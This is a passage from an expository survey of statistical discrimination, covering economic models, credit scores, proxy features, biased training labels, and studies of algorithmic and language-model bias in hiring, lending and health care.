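Average pay can differ even if both groups are equally skilled and everyone gets a job. Aigner and Cain explain this by assuming that employers dislike risk, and so pay less when they are less certain of a person's skill. After an employer sees a score, the remaining variance in skill is Var(q)(1 − γ), which in the example is 20 for the low-noise group and 69 for the high-noise group.

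Aigner and Cain give the employer the utility function a − be^(−cq), where b and c are positive. Each additional point of skill is then worth less to the employer than the one before, so hiring someone 10 points worse than expected hurts more than hiring someone 10 points better helps. With normal distributions, this employer values an applicant at

q̂ − k Var(q)(1 − γ), where k = c/2

The subtracted term is a discount for risk. If k is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the discount is 2 points for the low-noise group and about 7 points for the high-noise group. Average pay is then 48 for the low-noise group and about 43 for the high-noise group, although average skill is 50 in both.

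Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect was large. Big firms hire many people, so good and bad surprises average out. The least risk-averse employers would bid up the wages of the underpaid group, just as unprejudiced employers would in Becker's theory. And if the discount were large, someone could profit by developing a better test for that group. They put the pay gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling at perhaps 10 to 30%, which they thought was too large for risk aversion to explain. The model also implies that, among people with low scores, the high-noise group earns more. In the example this happens below a score of 40, but Aigner and Cain knew of no data showing this pattern.

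A pay gap can also arise without risk aversion, if information about workers helps a firm put them in the right job. *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives an example with three types of worker and two tasks. The table shows what each type produces.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second task | 0 | ½ | 3 |

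Groups A and B each have equal numbers of the three types of worker. In group A, the firm can identify every type 1 worker from the evidence but cannot tell type 2 from type 3. It can still put everyone in the right task, since types 2 and 3 both belong in the second one. In group B, the firm can identify every type 3 worker but cannot tell type 1 from type 2, so it puts both in the first task, where the type 2 workers produce nothing. If the firm pays workers what it expects them to produce, average pay is 1.50 in group A and 1.33 in group B.

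Neither group's evidence is better for every firm. At another firm, types 1 and 2 might both produce 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, while type 3 produces nothing in the first and 3 in the second. This firm needs to identify type 3 workers, which it can do only in group B. Its average pay would be 1.67 for group B and 1.33 for group A.

Both cases depend on the firm's ability to choose a task after seeing the evidence. This choice makes the highest output it can expect from a worker a convex function of its beliefs about that worker, so more precise beliefs either raise the average or leave it unchanged. When the firm has only one task, expected output is a linear function of its beliefs, so precision does not affect average pay. This is why the average estimates in the first example were equal.

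Chambers and Echenique prove that equally skilled groups are certain to have the same average pay at every possible firm only if a group's mix of skills completely determines its mix of signals. This condition holds exactly when, at each firm, every type of skill has a fixed value and each worker's pay is the expected value of their skills given the evidence.

Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022) interpret the condition more pessimistically in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*. If a given mix of skills can produce only one mix of signals, two equally skilled groups cannot have different signals, so there are no such groups to discriminate between. Whenever two equally skilled groups do have different signals, some possible firm will pay them differently on average.

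They also show which group loses, using a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if it is at least as useful for every decision and more useful for some. He proved that this holds exactly when the first source leads to beliefs that are more spread out around the same average. Escudé and colleagues replace "decision" with "firm" and "source of information" with "group of workers". A group with less informative signals then gets no more at any firm than an equally skilled group with more informative signals, and gets less at some firms. If neither group's signals are more informative, as in the example with three types, each group does better at some firms and worse at others.

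The same ranking determines which groups firms interview. Escudé and colleagues consider a firm that sees only an applicant's group and must pay for an interview to learn more. Every firm that interviews the group with less informative signals also interviews the other group, but some firms interview only the group with more informative signals.

A hiring bar is a simple case of the theorem, because the firm can only hire or reject. With a bar of 60, the employer gains about 0.6 points of skill above the bar per applicant from the low-noise group and 0.1 from the high-noise group. With a bar of 40, the gains are 10.6 and 10.1. The high-noise group gets more of the jobs when the bar is 40, but the employer still gains less per applicant from that group. These theorems cover all conceivable firms, so they do not give the size of the pay gap in any actual labour market. They also assume that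 employers know how informative each group's signals are and that competition passes the gains on to workers.

### Test scores and degrees

Economists have disagreed about which group's signals are less reliable. Phelps assumed that Black workers' skills vary more than white workers' do, which would make an equally noisy test more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible. They cited a 1973 review by Robert Linn, in which the SAT, the main American college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white ones. They also noted that the pay gap between Black and white workers widened with schooling and experience, as one would expect if employers gave less weight to Black workers' qualifications.

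More recent evidence on the SAT is mixed. A 2020 University of California report, quoted in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020), found that test scores predicted results better for under-represented groups than for other students. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses admissions records and transcripts from several of the most selective American colleges. Among students of the same race, gender and social background, test scores predicted first-year grades with a slope four times that of school grades. Less advantaged students did not do better at college than their scores predicted. However, this last finding is about average grades at each score, and one group's grades could still vary more widely around that average.

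In *College performance predictions and the SAT*, Rothstein (2003) argues that most studies of the test make unjustifiable assumptions about how students came to be in the sample. Using a different method, he estimates that the SAT contributes about 20% less to predictions of first-year grades at the University of California than the usual methods suggest. Much of that contribution comes from the score's correlation with the demographic make-up of students' high schools, and the part of the score unrelated to those characteristics predicts grades noticeably less well. This suggests that a simple correlation between scores and grades overstates how well the test distinguishes between students from similar schools, though it does not show that scores are noisier for one group than another.

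The reliability of the whole application matters more to an applicant than the reliability of any one test. Garg and colleagues model a college that combines noisy evidence such as grades, references and a test score. The college can correct for references that are known to understate one group's ability, but generally not for references that are less informative about that group. A test that is equally noisy for everyone therefore helps most where the other evidence is weakest, such as for a good student from a school the college doesn't know. But requiring a test also keeps out people who never take it. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that for every ten poor American students who score well enough for college, another five would score that well but don't take the exam.

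*Degrees of Devaluation* (Mishra, 2026) applies the theory to the growth of private colleges in India. In the model, employers see a graduate's degree and other evidence, such as the college's reputation or a family connection. This other evidence is noisier for graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for historically excluded communities. When many weak colleges open, employers think less of graduates in general. They rely more on this general opinion when they know less about the individual, so graduates from these communities lose more.

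Mishra tests this with a survey of about 80,000 people in 91 districts, conducted in eight rounds between 1987 and 2011. Among the cohorts that followed the expansion, graduates from outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes earned about 9% less in districts with average college growth than comparable graduates in low-growth districts. Scheduled Caste and Tribe graduates had a further earnings penalty of about 34%, which was absent before the expansion.

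The pattern fits the theory only loosely. Mishra acknowledges that the design does not cleanly identify the cause and that some checks gave less than clean results. The survey also doesn't measure how noisy employers' information is. The model's prediction applies to graduates with the same further evidence. If the average graduate really had become less able, that evidence would have worsened too, and average pay would have fallen equally in both groups. Noise would widen the gap in average pay only if employers believed that graduates' ability had fallen by more than it had, and such mistaken beliefs are a separate source of discrimination.

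### Credit scores

The most detailed evidence comes from American mortgages. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million people to property and marketing data, and tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default. They used applicants' names and addresses to infer whether they belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, and counted the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

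The score's accuracy is hard to measure because a lender never finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at applicants' other debts. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, so the researchers could check whether someone fell at least 90 days behind on these debts within two years of applying for a mortgage. Among people who got a mortgage, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

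They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. By another measure, R², the score explained 18% less of the variation in default for minority applicants and 16% less for low-income ones.

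The scoring model was one possible cause of the gap in accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids companies to use race in a credit score, and a single model trained mainly on white borrowers might fit other borrowers badly. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from each applicant's credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving both groups equal weight in training narrowed the gap much.

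Differences in the credit files explained more, accounting for about half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a serious default on record and never to have had a mortgage, both of which are associated with less accurate scores. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson propose that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence is only suggestive.

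A lender can see how many accounts are in a borrower's credit file, so it can give less weight to a score based on little evidence without knowing anyone's race. But this does not supply the missing evidence, and a good borrower with a thin file will still look much like an average one.

A score can have a lower AUC for one group either because it is noisier for that group or because the group's members have similar levels of risk, which makes them harder to rank. To separate these two causes, Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of lending in which risk and noise are normally distributed, as in Aigner and Cain's model. This required knowing how risky barely approved applicants were. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine their record of lending in poorer areas, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how often the additional borrowers defaulted. They estimated that the standard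 deviation of the noise in the score was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

In the model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. The gap reflects both noisier scores for minority applicants and their higher average risk of default. Blattner and Nelson calculated that if scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, and everyone's actual risk stayed the same, approvals of minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from applicants who are good risks but whom lenders now turn down.

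For low-income applicants, whom lenders also approve about 35% of the time, the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.8 points. A more precise score would identify good risks among them, but also people whom lenders now approve by mistake. The estimates for this group are less certain because the examinations had a weaker measurable effect on lending to them.

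## How a model recovers group membership it was not given

American credit scores leave out race because the law requires it, and some employers remove names and ages from applications before assessing them. A group-blind model, which has no group membership among its inputs, can still judge people by their group's average, which leaving out the group was meant to prevent. The model predicts by averaging over similar people, and people who share an address, a school or a hobby often belong to the same group.

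### How a correlated feature takes over the group's weight

Suppose the Blue and Green groups are the same size and have mean skills of 60 and 50, as before. There is no test this time, and the employer's records show exactly how skilled each earlier recruit was. The only feature is where people live. The east of the city is home to 20% of Blue people and 80% of Green people, and everyone else lives in the west. Within each group, people in the east are as skilled on average as people in the west, so an employer who already knows someone's group learns nothing more about their skill from their address.

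A model given both group and address would predict 60 for every Blue applicant and 50 for every Green one, and ignore the address. A model given only the address predicts the average skill of everyone in that part of the city. For the east this is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50, or 52, and for the west it is 58.

| Applicants | Share of their group | Average skill | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
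| Blue, east | 20% | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Blue, west | 80% | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Green, east | 80% | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Green, west | 20% | 50 | 58 | +8 |

With group membership as an input, the average error in every row would be zero. Without it, the model underrates Blue applicants in the east by an average of 8 points, because most of their neighbours are Green, and overrates Green applicants in the west by the same amount. Able Green applicants gain from removing the input. A Green applicant with a skill of 60 was underrated by 10 points when group membership was an input, and is now underrated by 8 in the east or 2 in the west. However, the predictions are no longer calibrated within each group. People with a prediction of 52 have an average skill of 52, but the Blue people among them average 60 and the Green people 50.

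Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let x be the feature, and let G be 1 for Green applicants and 0 for Blue ones. A linear model with both inputs predicts

a + βx + δG

Here β is the difference the feature makes among people of the same group, and δ is the gap between groups among people with the same feature. If the model has only x, the weight that fits the data best is

β + δπ, where π = Cov(x, G) / Var(x)

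π is the slope of the line that best predicts group from feature. It equals the correlation between the two, multiplied by the standard deviation of G and divided by that of x, so the feature absorbs the group gap in proportion to the correlation. In the example β is 0, δ is −10 and π is 0.6, because 80% of people in the east are Green and only 20% in the west. The weight on living in the east is therefore −6, the difference between 58 and 52.

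The average prediction is 56.8 for Blue applicants and 53.2 for Green applicants. Leaving out the group cuts the gap from 10 points to 3.6, or 36% of its original size, which is the square of the 0.6 correlation.

More complex models behave in the same way. For any set of features x, the most accurate prediction is

P(Blue | x) × (average skill of Blue people with x) + P(Green | x) × (average skill of Green people with x)

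Removing group membership from the data replaces each person's actual group with the best guess the remaining features allow. The model makes this guess implicitly, without being told that the groups exist. The guess affects the prediction only if Blue and Green people with the same features differ in average skill.

### Many weak features

One address is a poor guide to someone's group, but a model may have hundreds of features. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history contains many such weak clues to a person's gender.

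Suppose each feature follows a normal distribution in both groups, and the group means differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent within each group and the groups are the same size, the best possible guess at someone's group is correct this often:

| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice. Someone's postal district and school, for instance, partly carry the same information.

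Adding features also changes how the errors are distributed. If the employer also knows two more features like the address, each held by 20% of Blue and 80% of Green people, an applicant with all three gets a prediction of 50.2 and one with none gets 59.8. This assumes that, within each group, the features are independent of skill and of one another. The gap between the groups' average predictions grows from 3.6 to 6.6 points, most of the way back to 10. The share of Blue applicants who are badly underrated falls from 20% to about 10%, but the few Blue applicants with all three features are underrated by almost the full 10 points.

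A linear model can infer group membership by adding up weak clues. More flexible models can also use combinations of features that are uninformative on their own. Suppose half of the Blue group and half of the Green group live in the east, and the rest live in the west. Blue people in the east and Green people in the west all went to religious schools, and nobody else did. Neither region nor schooling alone helps to predict a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty. A model that adds one weight for region and another for schooling would not detect this pattern. A decision tree, which splits people by one feature and then splits each part by another, could recover the group exactly.

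Barocas and colleagues call this kind of information a redundant encoding of the group. They argue that in a large dataset, deleting the group variable and retraining can produce a model that is essentially equivalent to the old one. Their extreme example is a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model could beat random guessing in the United States because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income, and removing a few genetic markers would not change that. A short list of carefully chosen features may contain no good encoding of the group, so the problem is smaller for a ten-question form than for a browsing history.

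### What a feature can tell a model

A feature can have weight because it is informative about the trait itself. If people who do well on a sample of the work are better workers, and both groups do equally well on it, then π is zero and the whole weight is β.

Other features, like the address in the example, are predictive only because they indicate group membership. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes an imaginary bank whose model predicts loan defaults from two facts, whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. Each explains half of the variation in default risk. A statistician then adds marital status, which American lenders may not use to refuse a loan. Marital status now explains all of the variation, and the other two facts explain none because they had predicted default only by indicating who was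 divorced.

Many useful features are evidence of both skill and group membership. In the earlier aptitude test example, the score had a weight of 0.5 when the employer also knew the applicant's group. Without the group, the weight rises to 0.556, because a high score also suggests that the applicant is Blue. If the score is the only feature, equally skilled people get the same estimate on average whatever their group, so the higher weight does not disadvantage able Green applicants in particular. An employer who used the group directly would rate Green applicants 5 points lower on average than equally skilled Blue applicants.

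The gap returns when the employer adds the address. Living in the east now lowers an applicant's estimate by 2.8 points at any given score, and equally skilled Blue and Green applicants end up 1.7 points apart on average. Correlation with group membership is not enough to identify the features that cause this gap. The test score also correlates with group membership, because the groups differ in skill, but it does not cause the gap.

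Fagan's test is to add the group to the model and see which weights fall. It works well on invented numbers but has several problems on real data. One is that it requires knowing everyone's group, which many companies don't record.

The test also depends on people who are unlike most of their group. Suppose an employer has records on 1,000 Blue and 1,000 Green recruits, and 2% of the Blue recruits and 98% of the Green ones live in the east. Only the 20 Blue recruits in the east and the 20 Green recruits in the west help show whether address matters apart from group. If skill has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the estimate of β has a margin of error of about 3 points. The more closely a feature tracks group membership, the fewer such people there are, and the harder it is to establish that the feature is only a proxy for the group.

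A feature may also mean different things in different groups, in which case no single β exists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, consider college applications that include letters from teachers. If teachers are biased against one racial group, its members will get better college grades than their letters suggest. A model can detect and correct for this only if it has data on race. A group-blind model must treat the same letter the same way for everyone, so in this case leaving out race harms the group it was meant to protect.

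Even a weight that passes the test is hard to interpret. Fagan cites socioeconomic status, which is lower on average among African Americans partly because of discrimination. Income might well predict loan repayment among people of the same race, and so count as informative about the trait itself, even though discrimination contributed to the income differences. The weight might also reflect membership in another group that nobody measured, such as a religion or social class.

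Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic about detecting discrimination by algorithms, because an investigator can change one feature of an applicant and see how the prediction changes, which is impossible with a human recruiter. But when hundreds of features each carry a little information about the group, changing any one of them has almost no effect, even if together they move the prediction by several points. Changing them all at once would also alter much of the information the model uses to predict the trait.

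### Machine learning and mortgage default

A more powerful model can widen the gap between groups without getting better at inferring group membership. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence on how much each mechanism matters. It compares predictions of default on American mortgages from traditional statistical models and from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market based on these predictions, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

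Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. One is "triangulation", in which the model infers an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the features it has. The other is flexibility, the ability to fit relationships that a simpler model can only approximate.

Flexibility can affect groups unequally even if race has no connection with default once the other features are known. Suppose default risk is 2% for borrowers with middling values of some feature and 10% for those with low or high values, whatever their group. The Blue and Green groups are the same size, but three-quarters of Blue borrowers have middling values and only a quarter of Green borrowers do. In both groups, the rest divide evenly between low and high. The best straight-line fit is flat because both extremes are equally risky, so a linear model predicts 6% for everyone. A flexible model predicts 2% in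 the middle and 10% at the extremes. The average predicted risk therefore falls from 6% to 4% for Blue borrowers and rises to 8% for Green borrowers. The flexible model would make the same predictions if it were given each borrower's group. In slides on the paper, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2023) draw a similar case with a curved relationship, in which the group whose values are more spread out is worse off.

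Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes in interest rates mainly to flexibility. The models may still have been able to infer race, but the gap to recover (δ in the formula) may have been small, in which case even an accurate guess at a borrower's race would have added little to the prediction.

The comparison also measures only the change from one technology to the other, so it leaves out any group gap that the traditional model's weights had already absorbed. Results might differ for lenders who use shopping or browsing histories, or who predict something more closely tied to race.

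### Anonymised CVs

Employers who anonymise applications usually delete names and contact details but leave in languages, hobbies and voluntary work. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the remaining details affect how large language models assess candidates. They set the study in Singapore, whose population is about 74% Chinese, 14% Malay and 9% Indian.

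The researchers collected 100 real job advertisements, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity, and had a language model write one suitable CV for each. They then made 40 versions of each CV by adding a short section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, without changing the qualifications or work history. Each version suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One Chinese man, for example, spoke Mandarin, led a robotics club and built computers, while one Indian woman spoke Tamil and performed Bharatanatyam, a classical dance. The researchers gave these versions and the originals, 4,100 CVs in total, to 18 models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

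When asked to guess, the models identified the intended group almost every time. Tan and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender across the models tested. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but it needed several weaker clues to infer gender. Its gender score rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Thirty-two human volunteers did about as well when shown all the details. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary anonymised CVs would probably be harder to classify.

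In one hiring test, the models chose between each altered CV and its original, which had no section of personal details. If the additions made no difference, the altered CV would win 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. These are the average win rates:

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 59% | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| Mostly female | 64% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
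| Mixed | 65% | 61% | 59% | 58% |

Every group beat the original CVs, so the models tended to favour candidates with some personal details over candidates with none. Details that suggested a Chinese candidate helped most. Tan and colleagues compared all eight combinations of ethnicity and gender and found a gap of 6.5 percentage points between the best and worst in the average model.

In the other test, the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The gap between the best and worst groups was again about 6 percentage points. All 41 CVs for a job should have tied, but on average a group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs. This shortfall is much larger than the gap between groups, so most of it reflects the models' general sensitivity to irrelevant details.

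The gap between the best and worst of eight groups will be above zero by chance alone, so the consistency of the ranking is stronger evidence than the size of the gap. The models' rankings agreed moderately to strongly. Chinese men ranked first most often in both tests. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. Asking a model to explain its decision first did not reliably reduce the gap, which rose to an average of 7.2 points in both tests. Telling four of the smaller models that identical candidates should get identical scores reduced their average gap only slightly, from 6.7 points to 6.1.

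The models could infer candidates' ethnicity when asked, and their decisions differed by ethnicity, but this does not establish that they marked candidates down for it, because a robotics club might also be a sign of technical ability. Tan and colleagues respond with two findings. The order of the ethnic groups was much the same in all three types of job, although a robotics club should matter more in some than in others. When they repeated the direct comparison with four models and CVs that differed only in the languages listed, the Chinese version had the highest win rate every time. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

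The language test rules out hobbies and activities as the explanation, but it does not fully separate the effect of ethnicity from that of a language's usefulness at work. In a country where three-quarters of people are Chinese, an employer might value Mandarin for dealing with customers even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. To separate the two, the researchers would need candidates who speak a language not usually associated with their ethnicity, such as Malay candidates who speak Mandarin.

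## When the training label is itself a stand-in for the trait

In the address example, the employer's records showed exactly how skilled each earlier recruit was. The classic economic models also assume that employers eventually see what workers produce and so learn each group's average. But a company that trains a model usually has only a substitute for the trait, such as supervisors' ratings, length of service or cost.

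### Errors that more data does not remove

Let ℓ be the label, and let G be 1 for Green recruits and 0 for Blue ones, as before. Then

ℓ = q + bG + e

Here b is the average amount by which supervisors overrate or underrate Green recruits. The last term, e, is random error that averages zero in both groups and has no connection with skill or with the features. The most accurate prediction of the label is then

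(average skill of people with the same features and group) + bG

The random error averages out, but the bias b does not. Suppose both groups have a mean skill of 50 and supervisors rate Green recruits 5 points too low. Every Green applicant's score is then 5 points below the best estimate of their skill. Better features would not help, because even a model that predicted every rating exactly would give Green applicants with a skill of 60 an average score of 55.

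More data does not remove the bias in the ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 10 and there are 100 recruits in each group, the margin of error for the average gap in ratings is about 2.8 points. With 10,000 in each group, it is about 0.3. The employer gets a very precise estimate of the 5-point gap in ratings, but the gap in skill is zero. The predictions will also look calibrated, because the employer can check them only against the ratings.

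A model that includes everyone's group can correct for a biased test, as it could for the teachers' biased letters, but only if the labels are accurate. Suppose a test with a reliability of 0.5 understates Green applicants' skill by 5 points, and so do the ratings used as training labels. Among people with the same test score, Green recruits are on average 2.5 points more skilled than Blue ones, but their ratings are 2.5 points lower. The employer would conclude that the test overstates Green applicants' skill.

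Leaving group membership out of the model spreads the error across applicants instead of removing it. A group-blind model lowers each applicant's score by 5 points times the probability that someone with their features is Green. In the address example, everyone in the east, where 80% of people are Green, loses 4 points, and everyone in the west loses 1. Blue applicants in the east lose 4 points even though supervisors rated Blue recruits fairly. If no feature carried information about group, everyone would lose 2.5 points and the ranking would not change.

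### Health costs as a label for health need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 insured patients who identified as white.

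The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical spending the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for its programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

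The cause was the label, which was the cost of care. Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work or childcare makes it harder for poorer patients to get to appointments, and that Black patients also receive less care because they distrust the health system and because of how doctors perceive them.

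Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem. Black patients' costs averaged $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients, because Black patients were sicker. Their average score was also slightly higher.

Of the patients above the automatic cut-off, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. A better label would probably raise it less, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance, and made swaps in only one direction.

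To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of these patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
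| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicted the other outcomes fairly well. But switching the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The count of conditions is also a stand-in for need, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health is larger than the measured one. Neither label measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. As with the Austrian job-chances model, the hospital had to assume that predicted risk would identify the patients the programme could help most.

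The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues described the new label as a first step towards a future version. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers and the company were still working together.

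Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to choose patients, according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. At this hospital, the additional information made little difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

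### Experiments with deliberately biased labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias because they had measures of health other than cost. Most developers have only one label, so later researchers have deliberately corrupted the labels in existing data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using five tabular datasets and two medical imaging datasets. They either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They then tested each model on unaltered data.

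One dataset records whether people earn more than $50,000. A model trained on the original labels recognised high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap only to 9 points. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as lower earners widened it to 21 points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55.

The damage depended on how well the other features revealed the group. In the income data they predicted sex very well, with an AUC of 0.93. In a dataset on employment they predicted ethnicity much less well, with an AUC of 0.68, and changing every favourable label in the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 points to 9. The employment model became worse at identifying employed people in both groups, because the features did not reliably distinguish the people whose labels the researchers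 had changed. The error spread across both groups, as in the Blue and Green example.

Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding people from a disadvantaged group to the training data can do harm if their labels are biased. When 20% of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. But most of these differences could easily have been due to chance, so the evidence for this warning is weaker than the evidence that biased labels matter. The labels may also have been biased before the researchers changed any.

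Fairness rules may not help, because most of them use the label. Suppose an employer counts people rated 60 or more as qualified and hires the same share of the qualified people in each group. A Green recruit with a skill of 63 but a rating of 58 counts as unqualified, so rejecting similar applicants does not count as an error. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines biased labels in a simulated lending problem and finds that only demographic parity, which ignores the label, could remove the disparities. It worked only because the simulation shifted every label in the group by the same amount.

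### Questionnaires and strangers' impressions

No laboratory test measures motivation or personality, so a label for either can't be checked against one. Length of service is a convenient label for motivation, but people also leave jobs to care for relatives or because colleagues treat them badly. Employers also have this record only for people they hired.

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness, which covers organisation, productiveness and responsibility, is the closest of these to what employers mean by motivation. To train a model to estimate such traits from faces or video, developers need a score for each person in the training data. Some use questionnaires people filled in about themselves, and others ask strangers to rate people from a photograph or short clip.

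*First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on systems trained on strangers' ratings. Developers usually average several raters' impressions of each person and train the model to predict the average. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the raters, so a system can be very accurate by this measure even if the raters are wrong about everyone. In one large database of rated videos, the composite face of the people rated most extraverted looks female, and the composite of those rated least extraverted looks male. A model trained on these ratings would tend to score women as more extraverted than men, whether or not they are.

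Jacques Junior and colleagues cite several reasons to doubt such ratings. Impressions of the same person change with the photograph, and in one study, ratings of attractiveness varied more between pictures of one person than between different people. Another study found that people who judged others by appearance generally made worse predictions about them than they would have by ignoring appearance.

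Vendors rarely disclose the labels used to train their commercial systems. HireVue, which sells video interviews to employers, has said that its assessments give "excellent insight" into social intelligence, communication skills and personality traits, according to the slides for *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025). The accompanying paper describes the algorithms that firms use to assess personality as largely proprietary and opaque. Applicants therefore usually cannot tell whether a score predicts how people describe themselves or how a stranger would first judge them.

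### Photographs and later pay

Guenzel and colleagues tested a model trained to predict people's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire from their photographs. Kachur and colleagues developed it in 2020 with data from about 12,000 volunteers, and later expanded the training data to about 128,000 people. In the developers' own tests, the model's scores had correlations of 0.14 to 0.36 with people's answers. Co-workers' ratings are somewhat more accurate, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.41.

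These correlations imply that the estimates should shrink heavily toward the average. The reliability of an estimate is the square of its correlation with the trait, which is only about 0.13 even for the best-predicted trait. If the estimates were calibrated, people who scored two standard deviations above average on the questionnaire would be estimated, on average, at about a quarter of a standard deviation above average.

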